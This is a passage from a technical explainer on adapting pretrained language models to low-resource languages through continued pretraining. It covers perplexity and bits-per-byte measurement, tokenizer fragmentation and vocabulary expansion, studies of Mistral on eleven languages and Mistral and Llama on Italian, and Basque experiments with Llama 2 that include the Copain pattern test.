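# Teaching a pretrained language model a new language: what continued training does and does not teach it

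## How a model is trained further on a new language, and how the result is measured

Continued pretraining adapts a language model to a language that its original training barely covered. Engineers take a model trained mostly on English text and keep training it on text in the new language, called the target language. Most languages do not have enough text to train a new model from scratch. Zhu, Supryadi and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Large Language Models*, put useful pretraining at more than a trillion tokens, the short pieces into which text is split for the model. The Basque corpus that Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) used in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* has 4.7 billion tokens, less than half a percent of that. Researchers call languages with little digital text and few test sets low-resource, regardless of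 how many people speak them.

A pretrained model can already do some arithmetic, recall facts and continue a pattern of questions and answers, and in principle it doesn't need to relearn any of this in Basque. In practice the gains are uneven. When Elhady and colleagues trained a model on Basque text alone, it became much better at predicting Basque text, but its score on Basque exam questions rose only from 27.4% to 28.9%, on tests where random guessing scores 25.6%. Interpreting such a result requires knowing how the extra training changes the model and what each evaluation measures.

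### From the base model to the new language

The base model, meaning the model before the extra training, has learned to predict the next token. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and smaller probabilities to other tokens. Training computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.82 if "all" came next and 2.53 if "that" did, since the model gave "that" a probability of only 0.08. The training program then shifts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the average loss, and moves on to the next batch of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains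 the correct next tokens. Predicting what follows "The square root of 4 is" takes arithmetic, so the weights come to encode more than grammar.

Continued pretraining uses the same procedure on different text, which can be drastically different. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as continuing to train as if the new data came at the end of the original data. Indonesian made up 0.03% of the pretraining data of Llama 2, the Meta model family that Elhady and colleagues mostly used, and Basque and Arabic made up less than 0.005% each. A model trained on so little Basque starts with a high loss on Basque text, so the corrections to its weights are large, and they all adjust it towards Basque.

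That pull causes catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how updates that improve a model on a new task can disturb the internal representations it uses for older tasks, so that its performance on them drops sharply. When a model is adapted to a new language, the obvious loss is in its English, but the training can also weaken in-context learning, the ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. This ability isn't specific to any language, and most of the tests depend on it.

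### The usual recipe

Teams usually start with text from public web collections and add what they can find. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026), on a Slovene model, describes extracting more text from PDF files. More text does not always help. In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) trained one copy of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on 100 billion tokens of Portuguese and another on a selected tenth of that amount. The second copy did better in their evaluations and took a fifth of the computation. Portuguese has enough text to be selective, but Chichewa and Māori do not. For those languages, *BYOL* (2026) describes rewriting the available web text with a large commercial model and adding English text translated into the target language. The final mixture has equal parts of rewritten target-language text, rewritten English and translated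 English.

Careful teams also keep test text out of the training data. In *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, Chaudhary (2026) adapted two small models to Nepali, first deleting every document that shared a run of ten words with FLORES-200, a widely used test set of sentences translated into about 200 languages. Chaudhary also held back 30 megabytes of each language for measurement. Without such steps, a model may train on the text used to test it, and its score then overstates its ability. Jurafsky and Martin call this data contamination.

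The next decision is whether to change the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer built on other languages tends to cut the target language into many short fragments. Chaudhary reports that the Qwen3 tokenizer cuts Nepali text into 4.42 times as many tokens as the same text in English. A team can keep the original tokenizer, as Elhady and colleagues did, or add tokens for the target language, which is called vocabulary expansion. Each new token needs an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a paper on a translation system for 1,600 languages, describes a warm-up of 10,000 steps in which only the embeddings and the output layer change.

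The training run rarely uses the target language alone. In the mixtures of Elhady and colleagues, English makes up 20% of the tokens; Chaudhary used a gigabyte of Nepali and a gigabyte of English. Including English is a form of replay, a standard way to reduce forgetting by continuing to train on samples of the older data. It also improves the model's performance in the target language. Most of the training text is monolingual, but some teams add parallel text, which pairs sentences or documents with their translations. The system in *Omnilingual MT* trains on both kinds at once, with the name of the language before each monolingual document and a short translation instruction around each pair. The Slovene team instead trained in three stages, starting with one that included parallel data and using other mixtures in the next two.

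LoRA is another way to limit forgetting, and it also saves memory. Ordinary training may change every number in a weight matrix W₀. LoRA freezes W₀, trains two thin matrices A and B, and adds their product:

W = W₀ + AB

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension, or rank, of 16, A and B together hold 131,072, under 1% of that. Elhady and colleagues used a much larger rank of 512 and trained on Basque only. Their LoRA model kept most of its in-context learning ability, scoring 39.6% on a test of it, compared with 44.7% for the base model and 20.1% after full training without English. It learned to predict Basque text almost as well as the fully trained model, but scored only 28.0% on Basque exam questions, compared with the base model's 27.4%. They interpret this as a trade-off in which tightly limiting changes to the weights reduces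 forgetting but also reduces how much of the language the model learns. Earlier studies with better-tuned settings found that LoRA outperformed full training for low-resource languages when the mixture contained no English, so the better choice probably depends a good deal on those settings.

After training a model on raw text in the new language, many projects add supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. A test of the resulting chat model measures the combined effect of both phases. To measure the effect of the raw text alone, a researcher has to test the model before fine-tuning.

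### Perplexity

The most direct measurement uses held-out text in the target language and asks how well the model predicts it. Perplexity is the inverse of the probability that the model assigns to the text, scaled to the text's length. For a text of n tokens w₁ … wₙ:

perplexity = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, the same loss that training reduces. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The text has a probability of 1/64, and its perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from four equally likely candidates. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. On Basque text, the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights had a perplexity of 23.64 before continued pretraining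 and 3.58 after training on Basque alone.

Because the formula for perplexity divides by n, the number of tokens, it doesn't allow a fair comparison between models that split text differently. If a model gives a one-token word a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. If another model's tokenizer splits the word in two, and the model gives each half a probability of 1/4, the word's probability is still 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. The two models predict the word equally well, but the second has a quarter of the perplexity because its tokenizer splits the word into more tokens.

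Models with different tokenizers, such as Llama 2 and Meta's later Llama 3.1, cannot be ranked by these scores. This holds even though Llama 3.1 scored 2.18 on Basque before Elhady and colleagues had trained it on any Basque, which seems better than Llama 2's score after a full run. Comparing one model's scores before and after training is sound as long as its vocabulary stays the same.

A common fix is to use bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the text's probability divided by the text's length in bytes. That length does not depend on the tokenizer. The word with probability 1/16 takes 4 bits either way, so if it is eight bytes long, both models score 0.5. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) gives this independence from the tokenizer as the reason for preferring bits per byte to perplexity when tokenizers differ. Chaudhary used bits per byte to compare the same Nepali training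 data under three tokenizers, and the original tokenizer, with no new tokens, gave the best score on both models.

Even bits per byte is not quite neutral between tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, calculated the score of untrained models that spread probability evenly over the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. The score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 on English web text, 504 on Hindi, and 117,000 on Russian. In the same calculation, two released tokenizers of about 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text. The paper also compares versions of one network trained with 85 different tokenizers. Bits per byte correlated only weakly with their task scores, and the strongest correlation, −0.30 on school mathematics,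 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. These results may not carry over exactly to continued pretraining, because the models were trained from scratch. Still, the gap of 0.012 to 0.025 bits per byte between the two extended tokenizers in the Nepali runs with equal data is weak evidence that one model has learned more Nepali than the other.

### Tests, prompts and the score for guessing

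A model that predicts text well may still do poorly on useful tasks, as Jurafsky and Martin also warn, so most studies add tests of particular tasks. A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so testers use few-shot prompting, in which they write a few solved examples, add an unsolved one, and let the model continue the text. For a multiple-choice question, they take the label (A, B, C or D) to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Elhady and colleagues used five solved examples for most of their exams and one for reading comprehension.

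A low score may mean that the model does not understand the language, or that it has lost the ability to pick up a format from examples. Jurafsky and Martin note that even solved examples with wrong answers can improve results, which suggests that much of the examples' benefit comes from showing the format.

The adaptation studies use a fairly stable set of tests.

| Kind of test | What the model has to do | Score for guessing |
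|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | Assign a short text to one of a fixed list of topics | 1 divided by the number of topics (14% for seven) |
| Inference | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 33% |
| Reading comprehension | Answer a question about a passage, usually from four options | 25% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | Answer exam questions on facts, law, culture or language | about 25% with four options |
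| School mathematics | Solve a word problem and write out the number | close to 0 |
| Translation into English | Understand the target language, write English | none |
| Translation into the target language | Understand English, write the target language | none |
| Free writing | Continue a text or answer an open question | none |

Chance levels usually get too little attention. Before any adaptation, Llama 2 scored 32.5% on Arabic exam questions and 27.4% on Basque ones, but most of this gap arises because the Arabic exams often have fewer options. Guessing earns 29.0% on average on the Arabic exams, so the model was 3.4 points above chance in Arabic and 1.8 in Basque. Small tests also add noise. With 200 four-option questions, a model that only guesses will score anywhere from about 19% to 31%. A model can also score at chance without choosing at random. When Schaeffer and Koyejo scored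 untrained models on option letters, the models always picked the first option. This earned 22.95% on the widely used knowledge test MMLU, because the first option is correct for that share of the questions.

Guessing almost never gets a school mathematics question right, because the answer must match exactly. On a Basque version of a school mathematics test, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 got 2.4% right before continued pretraining and 9.6% after training on Basque mixed with English. Both scores are low, but higher than guessing would give.

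Automatic measures of translation such as BLEU count how many short word sequences the output shares with a human translation. A model translating into English already writes English fluently, so a rough grasp of the source may be enough for a fair score. Translating from English also tests whether the model can produce correct sentences in the new language. Free writing has no reference answer, so people or other models have to judge it, and a judging model can itself be weak in the language. For a similar reason, *BYOL* used a stronger model to rewrite Chichewa and Māori text for its data than to rewrite English, since errors were more likely in those two languages.

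Elhady and colleagues used exams originally written in Basque, Arabic and Indonesian wherever they could, to avoid the odd phrasing of translations. A translated test also tends to cover topics from the country where it was first written, so a good score may reflect what the model had already learned in English.

### Which ability comes first

Most studies measure the model only at the start and end of training, so they cannot show the order in which it learns skills. They cannot show, for example, whether it learns to recognise words before it learns to classify texts, or to classify before it can translate. Suppose topic classification rises by 30 points over a run and translation by five, each on its own scale. Classification may not have improved earlier, because all 30 points could have come in the last tenth of the run. To find the order, researchers need to save copies of the weights,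 called checkpoints, at intervals during training and run every test on each of them.

Separate runs on different amounts of text can partly substitute for checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during one long run, but a checkpoint saved halfway through differs from the result of a finished short run. Training usually ends with the learning rate, the size of each correction, shrinking towards zero, and that last phase tends to lower the loss. Chaudhary notes this difference for the checkpoints in the Nepali experiment, which were saved before the learning rate had fully decayed.

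Even a full record of scores during training can mislead when answers are marked pass or fail. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. At p = 0.5 the score is 3%, at 0.7 it is 17%, and at 0.9 it is 59%. Per-token accuracy rises by the same amount in both steps, but the score rises by 14 points in the first and 42 in the second. A plot of the score during training therefore makes steady improvement look like an ability that was absent for a long time and then appeared.

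*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that are missing in small models and appear in larger ones, and researchers have argued since then about whether these abilities appear suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the choice of measure. Quanta Magazine reported that in addition problems, models got more and more of the digits right as they grew, although their score for whole answers jumped. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the question as contested.

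Some evidence suggests that pass-or-fail scoring does not explain every jump. The 2022 paper had already tried partial-credit measures on three writing tasks, and the jumps remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams and replaced accuracy with a smooth measure, the probability of the correct answer. Performance still rose sharply only once the training loss had fallen below a certain point. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition from different random starting points fell into clusters even under a continuous error measure, so some jumps do seem to be real. The pass-or-fail argument establishes that a leap in accuracy does not by itself show when a model acquired a skill, which is a narrower claim than the word "mirage" suggests.

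In the Basque experiments, the point at which learning became visible depended on the measure used. In the run that mixed Basque with English, accuracy on the exam questions rose by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 of 10,000. Elhady and colleagues also tracked the perplexity of the correct and incorrect answer labels, and the gap between the two began to open early in training, while accuracy was still close to chance.

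## New tokens for a new language: Mistral and eleven languages

Vocabulary expansion adds entries to the tokenizer's list of text pieces, which has 32,000 entries in Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. The term is a little misleading because this list is different from the set of words a model can understand and use. Mistral 7B has no entry for the Korean word 처럼 ("like"), yet it translates Korean into English fairly well. An engineer could add the entry in a minute, but the model could not use it until the entry had a useful embedding.

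### What fragmentation costs

*Adapters for Altering LLM Vocabularies* (Han, Eriguchi and colleagues, 2024) compares how two tokenizers split the Korean word 처럼. The paper's new tokenizer, built partly on Korean text, keeps the word whole. Mistral's tokenizer has no token for the second syllable, 럼, so it uses one token for each of the syllable's three bytes, and the word becomes at least four tokens. For the same set of test sentences, Mistral's tokenizer produces about 150,000 tokens in Greek, 70,000 in Korean, and 54,000 each in Russian and Bulgarian.

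A model runs all its layers for each token it writes, so a word split into four tokens takes four runs instead of one. Generation slows further in long texts, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Fragmentation also uses up context length, the number of tokens a model can handle at once. At the Nepali ratio Chaudhary measured for Qwen3, 32,000 tokens of Nepali hold only as much content as about 7,200 tokens of English. Services that charge by the token also charge more for the same content in Nepali than in English.

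Adding a few new tokens can recover much of the lost speed. Yamaguchi, Villavicencio and Aletras (2024), in *How Can We Effectively Expand the Vocabulary of LLMs*, added 100 tokens to Llama 2. The model then wrote Telugu summaries up to 4.58 times as fast as before, Japanese ones 1.13 times as fast, and German ones at about the same speed.

The choice of tokens matters too. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and applies a fixed, ordered list of merges, each joining two neighbouring pieces. Many teams train a separate tokenizer on the target language and append the entries that the old one lacks. Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, explain why this wastes entries. If the old merges turn "information" into "inform" and "ation", adding "infor" and "mation" changes nothing, because the old merges come first and never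 produce them. When the team appended 32,000 tokens this way for each of 70 languages, the merges could not reach 8% to 10% of them. Continuing the old tokenizer's merging on the new text left no unreachable tokens, and the appended lists needed 3% to 10% more tokens than this method to encode the same text.

For some scripts, though, no number of merges is enough. The tokenizers of Llama 3 and Qwen3 first split text into chunks with a pattern that allows only letters inside a word, and merges cannot cross chunk boundaries. Devanagari, the script used for Nepali, shows many vowels as marks attached to a consonant. The pattern does not count these marks as letters, so it breaks *nepālko sarkār* ("government of Nepal") into six chunks. Chaudhary found that adding 1,000 tokens reduced Llama 3's Nepali text from 2.58 times the length of English to 2.32, and adding another 63,000 reduced it only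 to 2.20. After a small change to the pattern, 32,000 new tokens reduced it to 1.01. Romanization, which rewrites the text in Latin letters, avoids the problem without new tokens.

### Learning the embeddings: the VocADT experiment

A common way to get an embedding for a new token is to average the embeddings of the pieces into which the old tokenizer would have cut it. VocADT, the method of Han and colleagues, learns the mixture from data instead:

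E_new = A × E_old

E_old has 32,000 rows, one embedding per old token, and E_new has 50,000. The matrix A therefore has 50,000 rows and 32,000 columns, and each row holds the weights that combine the old embeddings into one new token's embedding. A token that appears in both vocabularies starts with a weight of 1 on its own old embedding and 0 elsewhere, so its new embedding starts as a copy of the old one. A token that the old tokenizer splits into m known pieces starts with a weight of 1/m on each, so its embedding starts as their average. Any other token starts with random weights that add up to 1.

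The team then trains on half a billion tokens per language with the ordinary next-token objective, changing only A. Afterwards it multiplies A by E_old, stores the result as the new embeddings and discards A. The model keeps its architecture and all its other weights. However, A has 1.6 billion entries, and the input and output embeddings each need their own copy, so the team trains a little under half as many parameters as Mistral 7B contains. The new token list also replaces the old one instead of adding to it, so English text is split differently too.

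The team built three models to cover the eleven languages, each handling English and four others: Swahili, Indonesian, Estonian and Haitian Creole for the Latin script; Korean, Greek, Russian and Bulgarian for mixed scripts; and Russian, Bulgarian, Ukrainian and Kazakh for Cyrillic. They compared these with the original Mistral and with three other methods. ZeTT uses a separate network, trained in advance, to produce embeddings for a new token list. FOCUS and OFA calculate weighted averages using word vectors from outside the model. Their developers intended both as starting points for further training, but the team did no further training here, and the resulting translations were mostly useless.

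The study measured the models only before and after continued training, so it doesn't show the order in which they learned things. The table shows translation quality on xCOMET, a trained scoring model whose scores run from 0 to 1, and accuracy on four-option reading comprehension questions. The Russian and Bulgarian figures come from the mixed-script model.

| Language | Into English | From English | Reading comprehension |
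|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.485 → 0.801 | 0.238 → 0.562 | 39.1% → 44.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.946 → 0.942 | 0.778 → 0.837 | 64.7% → 63.8% |
| Estonian | 0.722 → 0.899 | 0.309 → 0.643 | 43.9% → 53.8% |
| Haitian Creole | 0.554 → 0.669 | 0.308 → 0.329 | 39.7% → 50.7% |
| Korean | 0.882 → 0.755 | 0.703 → 0.598 | 66.6% → 61.6% |
| Greek | 0.438 → 0.760 | 0.384 → 0.413 | 44.2% → 56.6% |
| Russian | 0.959 → 0.927 | 0.900 → 0.854 | 72.7% → 69.6% |
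| Bulgarian | 0.952 → 0.918 | 0.899 → 0.859 | 67.4% → 69.8% |
| Ukrainian | 0.944 → 0.915 | 0.865 → 0.851 | 72.8% → 69.3% |
| Kazakh | 0.411 → 0.763 | 0.222 → 0.522 | 36.4% → 44.2% |

Averaged over the eight languages that ZeTT also covers, VocADT raised Mistral's score for translation into English from 0.742 to 0.834, while ZeTT reached 0.746. For translation from English, VocADT and ZeTT scored about the same, at 0.637 and 0.641, up from Mistral's 0.565. VocADT also raised the score on a two-option test of everyday cause and effect from 52.0% to 56.7%, but on inference only from 44.7% to 45.7%.

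Han and colleagues conclude that Latin-script languages and heavily fragmented ones benefit most. They argue that Greek was so fragmented that reducing the fragmentation made a real difference, whereas Korean, with less than half as many tokens, had less to gain. The table fits another explanation at least as well, which is that the languages Mistral already handled well may have had more to lose from a new tokenizer than to gain from it. All five languages that Mistral translated into English with a score below 0.75 improved, and all five above 0.88 got worse, though Indonesian only slightly. Kazakh uses Cyrillic and gained as much as Swahili, while Indonesian uses the Latin script and gained only in translation from English.

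Korean lost the most, and the paper suggests that mixtures of old embeddings cannot represent Korean syllables well. That seems doubtful, because Mistral's embeddings have 4,096 numbers each, and mixtures of 32,000 of them, with no limit on the weights, can produce practically any embedding of that size. Poor starting weights, or too little training to correct them, seem more likely causes. In a later run with one list for all eleven languages, the same formula scored 0.834 on Korean-to-English translation, up from 0.755.

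A larger problem is that VocADT had seen half a billion tokens of each language and the original Mistral had seen none of that text. Some of the gains in Swahili or Kazakh may come from the text rather than the new tokenizer. The second half of the study is a fairer test. The team trained all the weights of both the adapted models and the original Mistral on 5 billion tokens per language group, then on 15,000 translated sentence pairs per language. VocADT still led on average, by 0.899 to 0.875 into English and 0.779 to 0.757 from English, though it had the advantage of its earlier training.

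Different languages now benefited. In translation from English into the four Latin-script languages, the old tokenizer did slightly better, averaging 0.712 to VocADT's 0.704. Nearly all of VocADT's lead came from the Korean, Greek, Russian and Bulgarian group, where it averaged 0.854 to the old tokenizer's 0.801. A single Mistral model was the baseline for those four languages, and it may have trained badly. It scored 0.894 on Russian-to-English translation, below the original Mistral's 0.959, though the original was tested with five examples in the prompt and the baseline with none. For Ukrainian, which was in another group, the two tokenizers scored almost the same in both directions.

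### Where a new embedding should start

VocADT uses a training phase to find good embeddings. Most teams instead set the initial embeddings by some rule and let continued pretraining adjust them. In *Optimizing LLMs for Italian*, Moroni, Puccetti and colleagues (2025) tested how much the rule matters, using Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced both tokenizers with that of Minerva, a family of models trained from scratch on Italian and English. On Italian web text, this cut Mistral's average from 1.88 tokens per word to 1.39. Llama's vocabulary shrank from 128,256 entries to 32,768, which removed about a tenth of the model's weights.

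They compared four starting values on Mistral. One was random, and another was the average of the old pieces. The third mixed the embeddings of tokens that both lists share, giving more weight to those that a small Minerva model treats as similar. The fourth, their own method SAVA, fits a linear map from Minerva's embeddings to Mistral's. It uses the 16,438 shared tokens, for which both embeddings exist, and chooses W and b to minimise

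Σ ‖W × e_Minerva + b − e_Mistral‖²

The map then converts Minerva's embeddings of the remaining tokens into Mistral's space. The team trained all versions, plus a Mistral with its old tokenizer, on about 12 billion tokens, three quarters of them Italian, and scored each model after every tenth of the run. The original Mistral averaged 65.4% on the six Italian tests, which were machine-translated from English.

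| Starting value | After about 1.2 billion tokens | After about 12 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| Average of old pieces | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| Similarity-weighted mixture | 61.2% | 67.0% |
| Linear map (SAVA) | 64.0% | 67.0% |
| Old tokenizer kept | 66.6% | 67.6% |

Good starting values shortened training considerably. SAVA and the plain average took a fifth of the run to reach the random start's final level. By the end of the run, however, the three informed methods were within a tenth of a point of one another, and SAVA had almost no advantage over the plain average, which doesn't need a second model. None of the new tokenizers matched the old one on these tests, though the gap was only about half a point. In translation from English into Italian, SAVA finished slightly ahead of the old tokenizer, 88.3 to 88.1 on a 100-point scale.

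The checkpoints also show that translation recovered before test scores on Mistral. After a tenth of the run, the models that started from averages or SAVA already translated into Italian better than the original Mistral, but their average test scores were still lower. On Llama, translation dipped along with the test scores, so this order may not be general.

For languages with far less text, *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages* (Zheng, 2026) uses bilingual dictionaries to set the starting values of new tokens. The method uses a dictionary to align English and target-language word vectors, then starts each new token as a weighted average of the ten nearest English tokens. Zheng tested this on multilingual BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words and does not write text, in seven languages with between 1 million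 tokens (Manx) and 304 million (Sinhala).

The dictionaries helped only slightly. Compared with random starting values, they raised the average score for labelling parts of speech from 53.6 to 54.2, and for finding names from 41.0 to 43.6. Part-of-speech scores fell for Amharic and Sinhala, which had fewer than 1,000 dictionary pairs each. The test sets were small, with only 100 examples per language for names. Adding over 21,000 randomly initialised tokens to the unadapted model and training it further had a much larger effect, raising the part-of-speech score from 21.1 to 53.6. BERT's tokenizer cannot fall back on bytes, so it replaces any word it cannot build from its vocabulary with a single "unknown" marker. It therefore needs new tokens before the model can learn anything in a script its vocabulary lacks. Mistral and Llama can represent any word as bytes, so they need new tokens only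 for efficiency.

### How much text new tokens need

*LLaMA Beyond English* (2024) is the best-known warning against adding tokens for a new language. It found that a LLaMA model with its original tokenizer, trained on 0.5 billion Chinese tokens, did much better than one with an expanded vocabulary trained on more than 30 billion. The paper suggests that expansion may not suit training runs on the order of tens of billions of tokens. Few low-resource languages have that much text, so taken literally, this advice would rule out new tokens for nearly all of them.

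The old tokenizer also gave better results in Chaudhary's Nepali runs, which used a gigabyte of Nepali text and 32,000 new tokens. Llama 3.2 1B started at 0.766 bits per byte on Nepali and reached 0.471 with its old tokenizer, 0.483 with ordinary expansion and 0.509 with the repaired pattern. Qwen3 0.6B started at 0.852 and reached 0.501, 0.561 and 0.570. Every version improved substantially, but the improvement was 4% to 20% smaller with new tokens. Part of the old tokenizer's lead came from splitting the text into more tokens, which gave more training steps on the same text. Qwen3's training text came to 574 million tokens with the old tokenizer, against 392 million and 292 million with the extended ones. Tuning also mattered, since a higher learning rate halved the old tokenizer's lead over ordinary expansion on Qwen3.

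When there is very little training text, the number of new tokens matters a lot. Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted Llama 2 to each of ten languages with only 30,000 sentences, about 0.01 gigabytes. With 100 new tokens and a standard training recipe, the model translated from English worse than a model with the old tokenizer in six languages and better in German, Japanese, Swahili and, by a small margin, Sinhala. They then tried a better recipe, which trained only the embeddings and the two layers at each end of the model and used shorter text segments. With it, the model with new tokens beat the one with the old tokenizer in four of the six languages tested. The model with the old tokenizer did not get the better recipe, so this comparison favors the new tokens.

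The same team then varied the number of new tokens from 50 to 5,000, and quality generally fell as the number rose. The text comes to about 2,000 bytes per new token at 5,000 tokens, compared with 100,000 bytes at 100. Llama 2 hardly used the new tokens in its Burmese summaries, where their share fell 60% from its peak. The speed gains levelled off at around 1,000 new tokens. The team recommends 500 to 1,000 new tokens for translation, 100 for summaries, and the old tokenizer for anyone who doesn't need the extra speed.

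*Efficient Continual Pre-training of LLMs for Low-resource Languages* (Nag, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) shows that fragmentation also matters. The team trained Llama 3 8B on at most 30,000 sentences in each of nine Indian languages, with and without 100 to 300 new tokens. In the two most fragmented languages, Santali and Telugu, the new tokens raised summary scores by 47% and 10% and scores for translation from English by 14% and 2%. Santali's 47% is large because its score started low, rising from 9.5 to 14.0 on a 100-point scale. In the four least fragmented languages, translation from English got worse by 8% on average. Translation into English got worse in eight of the nine languages. These figures are probably biased towards new tokens, because the team tried three different numbers of new tokens for each language and reported the best result.

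The evidence does not support a single threshold, in gigabytes of text, above which new tokens help. The old tokenizer matched or beat the new ones in most of these comparisons, from 0.01 gigabytes up to 12 billion tokens. Its lead was smallest where the new embeddings were initialized sensibly and trained on plenty of text. With less than a gigabyte, adding a few hundred tokens seems defensible for a language that the old tokenizer fragments badly, but adding tens of thousands does not.

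### What new tokens do not teach

An embedding that starts as an average of old ones adds no new information to the model. Chaudhary checked this by adding the new embeddings without any further training, and the model's scores for the old tokens on English text stayed the same to within one ten-thousandth. A new token's meaning depends on the text used in later training. How a model learns to match a word with its translation is a separate question from how many tokens the word is split into.

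Han and colleagues found that Mistral's average score on a multilingual exam covering English, Indonesian and Russian fell from 52.5% to 48.5% with the new embeddings, even though its translation from English into Indonesian had improved. Mistral already handled all three languages well, so the drop may reflect the disruption of a new tokenizer more than a change in factual knowledge. Still, the result shows that a model does not gain knowledge just by using fewer tokens per word.

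The lasting gain is that Nepali text takes fewer tokens, which saves computation on every later request. For the same text, Chaudhary's repaired tokenizer needs 39% as many tokens as the old one on Llama and 23% as many on Qwen3, though the experiment did not establish that the models write equally good Nepali faster. Developers may accept a small loss of quality in return, especially for models that run on phones and laptops. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes such a case, an on-device model with 8 billion weights. Its developers copied the old embeddings, started each new one as the average of its pieces' embeddings, and trained the embeddings alone before training the whole model on a balanced mixture of languages.

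## Basque: text prediction improves before test answers do

Elhady and colleagues kept Llama 2's tokenizer, which already covers the Latin letters of Basque, and changed only the training text. They also scored the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 repeatedly during training, so their Basque results show the order in which its scores changed as well as the overall change.

### Two runs on the same Basque text

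The team trained this base model in two separate runs of 10,000 steps each. One run used only Basque. In the other, 20% of the tokens came from 500,000 English documents drawn at random from the Pile, a large open text collection. Each step covers 256 sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, or about a million tokens, so each run covers roughly ten billion. The Basque-only run therefore goes through its 4.7-billion-token corpus about twice.

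Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues (2024) collected the exam questions in *Latxa*, an earlier project at the same centre, from material written in Basque. There are 5,169 questions from exams for the official advanced language certificate, 352 reading exercises from the same exams, 1,715 trivia questions, and 16,774 practice questions for public-service jobs. The headline score is a plain average of the four percentages, so the 352 reading exercises count as much as the 16,774 public-service questions.

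Perplexity on held-out Basque fell from 23.64 to 3.35 when the training mixture included English and to 3.58 when it didn't. The average loss per token fell from 3.16 to 1.21 and 1.28 respectively, so training on Basque alone achieved about 97% of the loss reduction seen with the mixture. Exam accuracy differed much more between the two runs, rising from 27.43% to 34.14% with English but only to 28.89% without it.

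More than half of the gain in the mixed run came from trivia, which rose from 29.50% to 44.49%. Scores on the language certificate and the public-service exams rose by five to six points each. Reading comprehension finished at 28.12%, which is not clearly better than guessing on a test of 352 questions. After training on Basque alone, the model reached 34.07% on trivia and stayed within a point and a half of its starting score on everything else. It scored 1.86% on school mathematics in Basque, slightly below the base model, while the mixed run reached 9.60%.

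An earlier project gives a rough idea of how much such scores vary from run to run. Etxaniz and colleagues trained the same Llama 2 models on nearly the same mixture, for the same number of steps and with the same peak learning rate. On the same four tests, their models average 32.8% (7 billion weights) and 44.2% (13 billion), while the mixed runs of Elhady and colleagues average 34.1% and 42.5%. Two runs of nearly the same recipe can therefore differ by one or two points. The five-point gap between the two Basque runs is well beyond that range, but several of the later gaps are within it.

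The two perplexity curves look almost the same throughout training. The accuracy curves separate at around step 3,000, during the mixed run's eight-point climb between steps 2,000 and 4,000, and the Basque-only run never makes a similar climb. The mixed run's net gain over all of training is only 6.7 points, so its accuracy must have either fallen below its starting level before step 2,000 or dropped after step 4,000. An early dip would fit the measurements in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024), where models training on medical text first lost and then regained accuracy on medical tasks, while their perplexity on medical Wikipedia articles fell steadily.

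The Basque runs had nearly the same loss on Basque but quite different abilities in it, whereas earlier studies of models trained from scratch had suggested that models with similar loss have similar abilities. Someone adapting a model therefore can't distinguish a good run from a failed one by validation perplexity, the easiest thing to monitor.

### Copain: a test with no language in it

A low exam score can mean that the model knows too little Basque or that it no longer picks up the answer format from the solved examples. To tell these causes apart, Elhady and colleagues built Copain, short for "contextual pattern inference", a test made only of numbers and single letters.

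In one item, the prompt gives three completed lines, "85, 24, 63: 85", "29, 47, 79: 79" and "59, 77, 41: 77", and then ends with "19, 81, 88:". The model should continue with 88, because each earlier answer is the largest number in its list. Nothing in the prompt explains this rule. The other six tasks ask for the smallest number, the median, the one even number among odd ones, the one odd number among even ones, and the letter that comes first or last in the alphabet. Each task has 150 items, and only an exact match counts as correct.

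Five of the tasks use lists of three items and two use lists of four, so a model that picked an item at random would score about 31%. Llama 2 7B started only modestly higher, at 44.67%, and scored 43.43% after the mixed run. After training on Basque alone, it scored 20.12%, below random picking, which suggests that it often failed even to copy an item from the list.

### The damage comes in the first steps

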